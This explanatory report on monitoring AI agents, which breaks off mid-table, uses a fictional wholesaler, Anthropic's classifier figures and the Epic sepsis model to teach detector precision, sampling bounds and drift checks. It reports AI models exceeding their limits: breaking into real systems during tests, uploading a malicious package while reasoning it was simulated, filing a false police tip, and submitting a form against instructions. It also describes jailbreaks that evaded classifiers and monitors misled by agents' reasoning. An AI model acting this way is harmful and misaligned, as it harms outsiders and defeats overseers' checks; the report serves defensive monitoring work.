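The most obvious tool for Pellworth is gpt-oss-safeguard, because it applies the organisation's own written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes it as a research preview under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. The larger of its two sizes fits on one H100, an expensive data-centre chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. OpenAI's guide explains how to run the smaller one with ordinary desktop programs, and this setup may be fast enough for a few hundred emails a day. The model can return the number of the rule an email breaks and a short reason, which gives the reviewer somewhere to start.

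According to the guide, a conventional classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably do better than the model on a given task, and the model's accuracy falls slightly when it has to apply several policies at once. Pellworth doesn't have thousands of examples of dishonest emails to suppliers, so a model that works from a written rule is a sensible choice for checking them. The model would be a poor way to add up payments, since a fixed rule does that exactly.

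The users of Osprey and Coop that ROOST names are online services, such as Discord, Bluesky and Notion, which moderate what people do on their platforms. ROOST gives no example of a company using either tool to monitor its own purchasing agent. A firm like Pellworth would be among the first to try this, and should start with one task and keep its existing checks running.

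## How well do automated checks find bad outputs and actions?

Automated checks can't find a breach that leaves no sign in the material they read. For example, the checks that passed Pellworth's second payment to Harle Detergents didn't cover Harle's email saying that the new invoice replaced an old one.

### Fixed rules, classifiers and judges

Pellworth relies mostly on fixed rules and uses a language model to check some emails. It has no trained classifier yet.

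| Detector | What it reads | What it costs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Named fields, such as an amount, a supplier or a count of repeated tool calls | Staff time to write it, then almost nothing per run | Any breach its author didn't think to describe in those fields |
| Trained classifier | A text or a set of figures, which it turns into a score | Labelled examples and occasional retraining, then little per run | Breaches unlike its examples |
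| Language model as judge | A written rule and some or all of a trace | The most per run, and more for long traces | Breaches for which the trace contains a convincing excuse |

A fixed rule gives the same result for the same input and is easy to explain to a supplier. Its accuracy depends on what its author chooses to compare. Both of the compliance manager's drafts of the new duplicate-payment rule caught Harle's invoice, but the second compared a better pair of numbers, which raised precision from about 2% to 25% without machine learning.

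A classifier gives each item a score, say from 0 to 1, and someone chooses a threshold above which items are flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more breaches but also flags more acceptable runs. A vendor who quotes a recall of 99% without a false-positive rate has told the buyer very little, since a detector that flags every run has a recall of 100%.

Classifiers also need examples to learn from, and Pellworth has few dishonest emails. Anthropic trained the classifiers that guard its Claude models on artificial examples, which it generated from written rules that allow, for instance, help with college chemistry homework but not help with making certain restricted chemicals. Pellworth could do the same with its conduct policy, by having a language model write a thousand emails that promise early payment and a thousand that don't. But artificial examples contain only the situations somebody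 thought of, and nobody at Pellworth had thought of a corrected invoice before Harle sent one.

A judge needs no training examples. Staff give it a rule and a trace, and it returns a verdict and usually a reason. It is most useful to a reviewer when it also identifies the step where the run went wrong, which can be harder than detecting that something is wrong. In Harle's case, the agent released the payment, but its mistake came earlier, when it searched past payments for invoice 4471-B instead of 4471. A judge that pointed to the release would lead the IT manager to check the payment limit, which was fine. The same judge may also give different verdicts when it reads the same trace twice, much as the agents in the beer game placed different orders on identical data.

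A detector can work much better when it is given more of the surrounding material. Anthropic's first classifiers checked a user's input and the model's output separately, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless. Some had the model refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings". Others scattered a harmful question through computer code and asked the model to reassemble and answer it. Anthropic then built a single classifier that checks the output together with the input, and successful attacks by human testers fell by more than half. Harle's email and the earlier payment also looked harmless until someone read them together, although nobody was attacking Pellworth.

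### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose Pellworth applies one detector to all 2,000 of its daily runs, and 10 of them breach the conduct policy, a prevalence of 0.5%. With a recall of 90%, the detector flags 9 of the 10 breaches. With a false-positive rate of 2%, it also flags about 40 of the 1,990 acceptable runs. Only 9 of the 49 flagged runs are breaches, so precision is about 18%.

The general formula is

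precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Now suppose the agent improves and commits a breach in only one run a day, a prevalence of 0.05%. The detector still produces about 40 false alarms a day, because the number of acceptable runs has hardly changed, but it finds only 0.9 real breaches a day on average. Precision falls to about 2%, so a reviewer would open about 45 flags for each real breach, even though the detector is as good as before. A fall in precision can therefore mean that the agent has improved, and staff who judge a detector by precision alone might switch it off when the agent is doing well.

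Raising recall does little to improve precision. Even a detector that caught all 10 breaches would have a precision of only 20% if its false-positive rate stayed at 2%. Halving the false-positive rate to 1% without changing recall would raise precision to 31%. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.45% at the higher prevalence for half of all flags to be real. At the lower prevalence, it would have to fall to about 0.045%, or one false alarm in roughly 2,200 acceptable runs.

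Pellworth can also raise its current detector's precision by using it only on the riskiest work. Suppose 8 of the 10 daily breaches occur among the 300 orders. If the detector checks only orders, it finds about 7 breaches and raises about 6 false alarms, so more than half its flags are real. However, it no longer checks emails and invoices, where the other two breaches occur, so recall across all runs drops from 90% to 72%.

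A detector with low precision can still be worth using. If a reviewer's time costs €40 an hour, a six-minute review costs €4. At the lower prevalence, with a precision of 2%, Pellworth would spend about €180 on reviews for each breach it found. The six double payments that the IT manager discovered after Harle's case averaged about €1,200, and no supplier had reported any of them. Spending €180 to find each one would have been worthwhile, but it would be a waste to spend that much to find an email with a slightly rude tone.

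This arithmetic assumes that reviewers will still recognise a real breach after dozens of false alarms. But Srikumar and Nguyen write that cybersecurity analysts routinely miss critical signals among the alerts.

### Checking flagged runs a second time

A common remedy is to run a second, more careful detector on whatever the first one flags. Suppose Pellworth's IT manager adds a language model as a judge, with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 20%. The judge checks only the 49 flagged runs. On average, it flags 8.55 of the 9 real breaches and about 8 of the 40 false alarms. Using it on all 2,000 runs would be impractical because it would produce about 400 false alarms a day.

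| | 10 breaches a day | 1 breach a day |
|---|---|---|
| Real breaches flagged by the first detector | 9 | 0.9 |
| False alarms from the first detector | 40 | 40 |
| Precision after one check | 18% | 2% |
| Real breaches left after the judge | 8.55 | 0.86 |
| False alarms left after the judge | 8 | 8 |
| Precision after two checks | 52% | 10% |

Precision nearly triples at the higher prevalence. Total recall falls to 85.5% (90% × 95%), because both detectors must now flag a breach before it reaches a person.

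Whether the judge is worth using depends on what a missed breach costs. It saves Pellworth about 32 reviews a day, worth nearly €130, but it also discards a real breach roughly every other day. It breaks even if the average missed breach costs about €290. Most of the agent's mistakes are small, such as a wrong delivery date in an email, and the judge is worth having for those. Mistakes in payments can cost much more, so Pellworth would do better to send flags on payments straight to a clerk and use the judge for emails.

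If the judge costs two cents a trace, running it on only the flagged runs costs about €1 a day. Running it on all 2,000 runs would cost €40 a day, or €14,600 a year.

The two detectors' mistakes are often correlated, but all of these figures were calculated as if the judge were no more likely to be wrong about a flagged run than about any other. The 40 acceptable runs that the first detector flagged are the ones that look most like breaches, and whatever made them look suspicious may mislead the judge too. Suppose a hotel chain is opening a new site and Pellworth's agent orders 600 boxes of bin liners. A fixed rule flags the order because it is far above last year's, and a judge that reads the same order history will probably flag it too. Only the hotel's email explains the order, and neither detector has read it.

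If the judge upholds 60% of the false alarms instead of 20%, precision after two checks falls from 52% to 26%. A judge that repeated the first detector's verdicts would leave precision at 18%. Pellworth should test its judge on runs that the first detector has flagged, because a score from a random sample of acceptable runs would probably overstate how well the judge rejects false alarms.

Overlap does less harm to recall, and may even help it. A breach that is obvious to one detector is often obvious to another, so the judge might keep nearly all of the 9 real breaches. But it can't recover the tenth, which is never passed to it. To find that one, the IT manager could run both detectors on everything and flag any run that either detector marks as a breach. If their errors were independent, the two detectors together would miss only one breach in 200, but they would raise about 430 false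 alarms a day. They would miss more breaches if their errors overlapped, because each detector would be more likely to miss a breach that the other had missed.

Detectors are most likely to miss the same problems when they share a model, training data or evidence. In Anthropic's shop, for example, an AI "CEO" approved lenient requests from an agent that ran on the same model. The best way to reduce this overlap is to give the second detector information the first didn't have, such as a supplier's original email or a record from another system.

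### How Anthropic cut the cost of checking

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for a two-stage system that reviews exchanges between users and Claude for dangerous material, particularly help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. However, it increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%, and Claude refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

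The classifier that read inputs and outputs together was harder to fool, but it increased computing by 50%. Anthropic therefore added a first check that needs less computing. It screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. The first check can flag many harmless exchanges because a flag leads to a closer look, not a refusal. According to United Nations University, it flags about 5.5% of exchanges. In the finished system, Claude refuses only 0.05% of harmless requests, which suggests that the more powerful classifier clears about 99 of every 100 flags. By comparison, Pellworth's imagined judge cleared 80 of every 100 false flags.

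The check that needs less compute is a *probe*, a small classifier whose input is the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. Anthropic also found that the probe and the ordinary classifier tended to catch different things, which supports the advice to give two detectors different evidence. The final decision combines their scores, and the whole system adds about 1% to compute.

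Much of the saving in computing comes from the probes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the system, reports that the system needs over 40 times less computing than the classifier that reads every exchange in full, and 8 times less than a two-stage system without probes. Two-stage checking alone therefore reduces computing roughly fivefold, and adding probes reduces it a further eightfold.

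Most deployers can't install a probe, because a firm that reaches a model over the internet receives its text but not its internal numbers. Judging by Anthropic's figures, if such a firm copied the two-stage design with ordinary classifiers, it would add closer to 8% than 1% to the computation. A firm that runs an open model on its own computers could try a probe, but would need someone who knows how to train one. Pellworth's fixed rules are a reasonable substitute for the lightweight check where the breach shows up in an amount, a date or a supplier's name.

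At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, Pellworth would get only about one false alarm a day. With 10 breaches a day and a recall of 90%, nine flags out of ten would be real. With one breach a day, nearly half would be. But a wholesaler probably wouldn't get near this rate. Anthropic's classifiers look for a narrow range of dangerous subjects that rarely come up in ordinary use, whereas a policy on honest negotiation applies to hundreds of Pellworth's emails a day, many of them close to breaking it. For example, an email that mentions a real quote from last month is much harder to classify than a question about nerve gas.

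The recall figures don't transfer either. Anthropic had people attack the new system, and in over 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts they found one serious weakness. This is strong evidence about deliberate attacks of the kind the testers tried, but Pellworth's breaches are mostly honest mistakes. Anthropic was also testing its own product, though it published the earlier version's weaknesses along with the improvements.

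### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic uses classifiers to monitor what users ask Claude to do. It has also had to search for things Claude did on its own, with more mixed results.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic had found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts (its term for traces). It reported in September that it had used an AI agent to search for the transcripts to scan, and that this search had missed a batch containing a fourth incident, from January. The missed batch was discovered in August, while staff were assembling files for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

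The fourth incident shows why coverage, the share of runs that reach the detector, matters as well as recall on those runs. Multiplying the two gives the share of all breaches the detector finds. Pellworth's buyers might sometimes have the agent place orders through a supplier's website, in runs that never reach the trace store. If that leaves coverage at 80%, a detector with 90% recall finds 72% of breaches. Testing the detector wouldn't reveal the gap, but the IT manager could find it by comparing the number of orders in the accounting software with the number of order traces.

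Low coverage can also be deliberate. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that network engineers who had too much data to keep turned to sampling, for example by logging one packet in every 1,000. Sampling shows overall traffic well but is poor at catching rare events. A detector that read one in 1,000 of Pellworth's runs would read two a day and, with ten breaches a day, would find one about every 100 days.

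After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and no others as serious. The first scan had almost no precision, since it passed on 9.2 million transcripts to find seven bad ones, but this didn't matter because no person had to read them. Reading them at three minutes each would have taken 230 people a year.

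The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but this is weaker evidence that it would find unknown ones. Claude judged runs by Claude models, so if the models tend to overlook a type of mistake, both the model that made it and the one that reviewed it could have missed it.

Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the incidents from July. Some were newer monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors would have missed the most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, so the monitor concluded that no real harm was being done. The monitors caught the other incidents.

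Other monitors did better. The classifiers that normally guard one of Anthropic's public models against cyberattacks would have blocked all three of the main incidents, and the ones that screen Claude's unsupervised actions in its coding product would have blocked two. Anthropic also reports that its new monitors for live runs catch this behaviour reliably. These results are encouraging, but three incidents are a very small test, because a detector that catches only half of such runs has a one-in-eight chance of catching all three.

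One of Anthropic's experiments suggests a way to make judges harder to mislead. Researchers gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the preceding context. The fresh copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model could apparently read the evidence correctly, but its earlier conclusions had misled it.

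The difference from the classifiers, which improved when they read more of the exchange, probably lies in who wrote the extra material. A user's question or a supplier's email is evidence about the situation, while an agent's reasoning is an argument for what the agent is about to do. Pellworth could show its judge Harle's email, the delivery note and the payment records, but leave out the agent's stated reason, "New invoice, goods received, within limit". Anthropic didn't test this as a way to build a monitor, so Pellworth would need to try it on its own traces before relying on it. In general, models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable sign of what they are doing.

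### A false police tip, found after 72 days

On 18 July 2026 a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*).

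Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. The police called the delay unacceptable. They hadn't known about the tip either, because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Police officials didn't explain why, so it is hard to say whether the filter works well or stopped this tip by luck.

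The model's instructions help explain how the run could have looked acceptable. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's report, which lists actions the model was not allowed to take, such as buying things, opening accounts or sending anything destructive, but adds that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A judge that compared the trace with this list might well have passed it, because a detector has the same gaps as the policy it enforces. Similarly, Pellworth's agent did not break the wording of rule P3 when it paid Harle's corrected invoice.

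In another run, the same model submitted a form on a government website even though its instructions told it to stop before doing so. Only this run went against an explicit instruction, but a fixed rule could have caught both by holding any run in which the model is about to submit a form to an outside website. The rule wouldn't need to detect that a tip was false. It would produce many false alarms if submitting forms were part of the agent's normal work, as it might be at Pellworth, but an agent only trying out example tasks has little need to submit anything.

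A delay of 72 days would be awkward for an ordinary firm. Pellworth keeps the traces of routine emails for 90 days, so staff who found a false statement to a supplier after 72 days would have 18 days left to save the trace and find similar cases. They would also have to tell the supplier, who might have acted on the statement weeks before. Pellworth's nightly check found Harle's double payment in nine hours because it compared the payments with a delivery record that the agent hadn't written. There is often no such record to check an agent's false claim to an outsider against, so these claims are among the hardest breaches for an automated check to find.

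Anthropic has responded with better detectors and with limits. It ended the test that produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that it has also restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic can scan hundreds of millions of transcripts, yet for now it is restricting access instead of relying on its monitors to detect misuse. A wholesaler with three clerks and two buyers has even more reason to restrict any access its agent can do without.

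Anthropic says its new tools for detecting and blocking such behaviour stopped all of the reported cases in testing. A deployer should expect similar claims from vendors, and should ask how many cases were tested, whether the developers had seen them while building the tool, and how many acceptable runs the tool blocked. Known cases include only those that somebody found, so to estimate how many breaches a detector misses, staff have to read some of the runs it didn't flag.

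## How can an organisation measure failures and notice that a system is getting worse?

Staff can estimate how common breaches are by reading a random sample of all runs, but not by counting flags. Pellworth's imagined detector raises about 49 flags a day whether there are 10 breaches and a false-positive rate of 2%, or one breach and a false-positive rate of 2.4%. A manager who watched only the flag count would miss this tenfold difference in breaches.

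The count of known breaches is no better, because it depends on how hard people look for them. When Pellworth ran its nightly check on old payments, the number of known double payments rose from one to seven, though the agent had made no new ones.

Large social networks therefore have reviewers judge random samples as well as flagged posts. They usually sample by views, so posts seen by more people count for more. Pellworth cares more about money than views, so it might review 200 payments and orders for every 100 emails. It then has to correct for the uneven sample. If reviewers find two breaches in the 100 emails and none in the 200 payments and orders, the raw rate is 2 in 300, or 0.7%. But emails make up 45% of all runs, so the best estimate of prevalence is 45% of 2%, or 0.9%.

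### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers read 300 random runs and find no breach. If the true prevalence is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. For a sample of n runs,

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is a 95% upper bound. If prevalence were any higher than that, fewer than one sample in 20 would come out clean.

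At Pellworth, a 1% breach rate means 20 breaches a day. Reading 300 traces takes 15 hours, and even if none of them shows a breach, the agent could still be breaking the policy 20 times a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1%, or two breaches a day, requires 3,000 clean runs and 150 hours of reading. If Pellworth read ten runs every working day, this would take more than a year, and the model would probably have changed by then.

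Finding one breach in 300 gives a best estimate of 0.33% for the breach rate and an upper bound of about 1.6%. All these bounds assume that reviewers recognise every breach they read. If they recognise only 80%, finding no breaches in 300 gives an upper bound of 1.25%.

The same arithmetic limits what Pellworth can learn about its detector's recall. The detector leaves about 1,950 runs a day unflagged. If Pellworth checks a sample of 300 of those and finds no breaches, the detector could still be missing nearly 20 a day. If it catches nine a day, its recall might be as low as 32%, even if the vendor promised 90%.

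A housing office that uses AI to draft 50 decisions a month can read them all and count how many were wrong, apart from its reviewers' own mistakes. This tells it less about future drafts. After 50 drafts with no errors, future drafts could still have an error rate of up to about 6%. After a year and 600 error-free drafts, the rate could still be up to 0.5%, and lowering that bound to 0.1% would take five years without an error. The office can still catch individual errors, but it can't honestly claim a very low failure rate after a few good months. If even one mistake in 1,000 would be unacceptable, it needs a limit or an approval gate, because sampling would take too long to show that the error rate is low enough.

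### Changes in the work

A clean sample from March is weak evidence about September if the agent's work has changed in between. Specialists distinguish several kinds of drift:

- *Data drift* is a change in the inputs. A hotel chain refurbishes its rooms, and Pellworth's invoices get larger.
- *Concept drift* is a change in the right answer for the same input. Harle starts billing pallet deposits separately, so a second invoice for one delivery, once a likely duplicate, is now normal.
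- *Label shift* is a change in how common each right answer is. Fraudulent invoices rise from one in 1,000 to one in 200, but each looks just like the old ones.

Rao and colleagues list the detection of drift among the open challenges in monitoring. For data drift, at least, a simple measure exists. Lenders have long used the population stability index to check whether today's loan applicants resemble the ones on whom they built a credit score. Staff sort cases into bins, compare each bin's share with its share in a reference period, and add up

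(actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

over all the bins. Here is the calculation for Pellworth's invoices:

| Invoice size | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €300 | 50% | 35% | −0.15 × ln 0.70 = 0.053 |
| €300 to €1,200 | 30% | 35% | 0.05 × ln 1.17 = 0.008 |
| Over €1,200 | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln 1.50 = 0.041 |

The total is about 0.10. By a common rule of thumb, a value under 0.1 means little change and one over 0.25 means a large change, so Pellworth's result is worth checking briefly. The buyers may know at once that the refurbishment caused the change.

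The index shows a shift in invoice sizes, but not whether the agent handles larger invoices badly. It also misses changes in anything staff haven't sorted into bins. Harle's corrected invoice was about the same size as the original, so a hundred invoices like it would barely have changed the index.

Small samples cause false alarms. Even when nothing has changed, chance produces an average value of roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of cases. That is 0.0025 for three bins and 800 invoices, but 0.18 for ten bins and the housing office's 50 cases, so the office would pass the 0.1 mark by chance in most months.

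### Changes in the results

A control chart tracks results instead of inputs. Pellworth's clerks approve about 500 large invoices a week, and suppose they normally correct 2% of the agent's entries. The usual upper limit is three standard errors above the average:

0.02 + 3 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.039

If clerks correct more than 3.9% of invoices in a week (20 or more), someone investigates. With a steady 2% error rate, this would happen by chance about once in six years. If the rate doubled to 4%, corrections would probably exceed that limit within two weeks. A rise to 3% is much harder to detect, because corrections would exceed the limit in only about one week in eight. Many firms therefore also investigate after eight weeks in a row above the average.

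The chart also has a lower limit, at about 0.1%. A week without any corrections would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Either the agent has improved or the clerks have stopped reading closely, and the chart can't show which because it counts only the corrections clerks make.

The housing office has 50 cases a month and the same 2% average, so its upper limit is 7.9%, which four corrections in a month would just exceed. If its error rate tripled to 6%, the monthly rate would still fall below the limit in about two months out of three.

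### Changes by the provider

Pellworth retests its agent whenever the model version changes. But the provider might change a safety filter or the hidden instructions around the model without changing the version name, and Pellworth's register would still look correct.

A fixed test set can reveal such a change. The IT manager keeps 200 stored cases with agreed answers, including Harle's, and runs them every Monday in a copy of the system that can't send money or email. One Monday the agent gets 196 right, and the next Monday it gets 190. Because the cases are identical, the IT manager can compare the results one by one. Seven cases that passed the first time now fail, and one that failed now passes. If nothing had changed, each of these eight switches would be about equally likely to go either way, and seven or more of the eight would be new failures only about 3.5% of the time.

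That justifies running the set again, but not blaming the provider. Language models can answer the same question differently on different days, as the beer game showed, so the IT manager should first run the set several times on an unchanged system to see how many results change by chance. If the drop is real, Pellworth can narrow the agent's permissions or return to an older version, which some providers keep available for a while.

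Pellworth chose many of the test cases because they were difficult, so a score of 98% on the test set doesn't mean that 2% of live runs go wrong. Only a random sample of live runs gives a good estimate of how often they do. The test set also goes out of date, as it did when the compliance manager rewrote the rule on duplicate payments and some of the stored answers became wrong. Staff who adjust the agent's instructions until it passes every test may improve little else, so Pellworth should keep some of the cases from them.

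The test set is most useful alongside the other two measures:

| Fixed test set | Invoice sizes | Correction rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Steady | Rising | The model or its settings have changed |
| Steady | Shifting | Rising | The agent is struggling with new kinds of invoice |
| Steady | Steady | Rising | The right answers have changed, or the clerks are stricter |
| Steady | Shifting | Steady | The work has changed and the agent is coping, or the clerks are missing its mistakes |

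### Results that arrive late or never

Clerks correct an invoice on the day they see it, but other results take much longer to appear. A bank may wait years to learn that a loan has gone bad, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

Late results make recent work look better than it is. If Pellworth compares complaints about January's payments with complaints about March's, March will look better because suppliers have had less time to notice errors. The comparison is fairer if Pellworth counts only complaints made within 30 days of each payment. Some results never arrive unless someone sets out to get them. A bank could approve a small random share of borderline applicants whom its model would refuse, and see how many repay. Pellworth can ask a buyer to check a sample of the agent's claims to suppliers, since a supplier who believes a false claim won't complain.

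Missing results are hardest to deal with when people act on a warning. If a hospital's software predicts that a patient will become seriously ill, and the patient stays well after treatment, nobody can tell whether the warning was right.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies the patient-record software at many US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

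In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 27,697 of the university's patients across 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 cases, and the model missed 1,709 of them, a recall of 33%. It still raised alerts on 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of those alerts were right, so staff had to assess roughly eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model did identify 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, 7% of the sepsis cases.

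Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap partly to how Epic defined its target. Epic had trained the model to predict when clinicians would step in, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of US health agencies and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

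A sepsis alert about a patient already on antibiotics improves the model's statistics without helping anyone. The model's first version used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Researchers later thought that some of its data might also reflect doctors' own suspicions, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Pellworth would make the same mistake if it credited a detector with catching payments that a clerk had already stopped.

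The pandemic then changed who was in hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020, after nurses complained. Across all 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert had reached 11% in the second week after the first cases, higher than in any of the eight weeks before them, so a control chart might have prompted a review a week or more before the nurses did. The chart wouldn't have shown that the model was wrong, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker, which could explain the higher share. The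 study didn't measure the model's accuracy.

Results also varied between hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies of the first version and got an average AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUC ranged across nine hospitals from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

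### The second version

Epic told Becker's that it had begun work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022 (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). The new version uses an international definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Three years later, in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

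Those counts come from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the largest test of the new version so far. Four health systems tuned the model and then used it for live alerts while the old one ran silently. Across 227,091 hospital visits, the new version did better at all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The researchers then found the score at which each system would catch 60% of the cases the model could assess.

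| Health system | Score needed | Flagged visits with sepsis | Sepsis cases the model could not assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 20% |

A hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. At Michigan, Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of those cases. The last column of the table counts patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the score at that stage, and the study left these patients out. Counting them as misses lowers recall at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

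Most flagged patients still didn't have sepsis. Wong and colleagues also warn that live alerts may have inflated the model's accuracy in their 2026 study. Under Sepsis-3, a case counts only if clinicians order cultures and antibiotics, which an alert may prompt them to do. The rate of sepsis didn't change after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

A silent test avoids that problem, because nobody sees the scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, silently tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 visits to a Massachusetts hospital group before deciding whether to use it. The AUC was 0.89 with the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 with the one behind US hospital quality reports and 0.85 with one designed for public health surveillance. Sepsis prevalence ranged from 1.2% to 2.9% across the definitions.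 The model, patients and scores were the same each time, so a hospital that changed its definition between two reports could easily mistake the difference for drift. The researchers also recalculated accuracy every week for nearly six months and found no drift.

Results also depend on whether an organisation evaluates a system by patient or by individual prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested an untuned copy on 31,951 hospital stays. When they judged each stay by its highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. When they judged each hourly score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The hourly results are closer to a nurse's experience of the alerts. Silencing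 alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for overload, reduced the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, useful ones. Dutta and colleagues got an AUC of 0.84 with the same eight-hour window, so local training may help a great deal, though the two teams' methods differed.

Epic's separate sepsis model for children needs its own tests. In 166,943 emergency visits by children in New York, it detected 36% of the 189 sepsis cases, and only 3% of its alerts were correct, according to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*.

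The second version is clearly better for adults, but these studies measured predictions, and none shows that fewer patients died. A hospital would also need to track how quickly staff treat patients after an alert and what happens to those patients.

### How many hospitals test their models

Most US hospitals that use predictive models say they test at least some of them on their own patients. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports on a national survey to which about half of hospitals replied. In 2024, 71% used such models in their patient-record software.

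| Check on the hospital's own data | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

Another 18% answered "don't know" about monitoring after launch, although the survey was meant for whoever knew most about the hospital's IT. The survey didn't ask how thorough the checks were, so one look at last year's figures could count the same as a weekly chart.

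A *Health Affairs* study that the University of Minnesota summarises reports lower figures, of 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias. In Chang and colleagues' survey, similar shares of hospitals tested all or most of their models in 2023, so the two studies probably don't conflict.

Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals were more likely to check accuracy and bias locally if they had high operating margins, built their own models or belonged to a larger system. In the 2024 survey, 76% of hospitals in a system had tested accuracy, apparently for all or most of their models, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. For monitoring after launch, the figures were 62% for hospitals in a system and 38% for independent ones. Independent hospitals were also less than half as likely to use predictive models, so fewer of their patients are exposed to an untested model.

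Even with enough money, a small hospital may have too few cases to judge how well a model works. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had 102 sepsis cases between them in nearly six months. If one of them had 51 cases and the model caught 60%, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 13 percentage points, too wide to tell a fairly good model from a poor one. Hospitals of that size would learn more by pooling their results, provided they used the same definition of sepsis and the same version of the model.

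## Do human review and approval catch what automated checks miss?

Pellworth's control chart counts only the mistakes its clerks notice. If they correct 2% of the agent's large invoices but notice only one error in six, the agent gets about 12% of those invoices wrong.

People do three jobs around an AI system, and each needs different things.

| Job | Time | Knowledge | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
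| Approve an action beforehand | A minute or two, while the agent waits | What the agent is about to do, and what somebody asked it to do | To refuse this one action |
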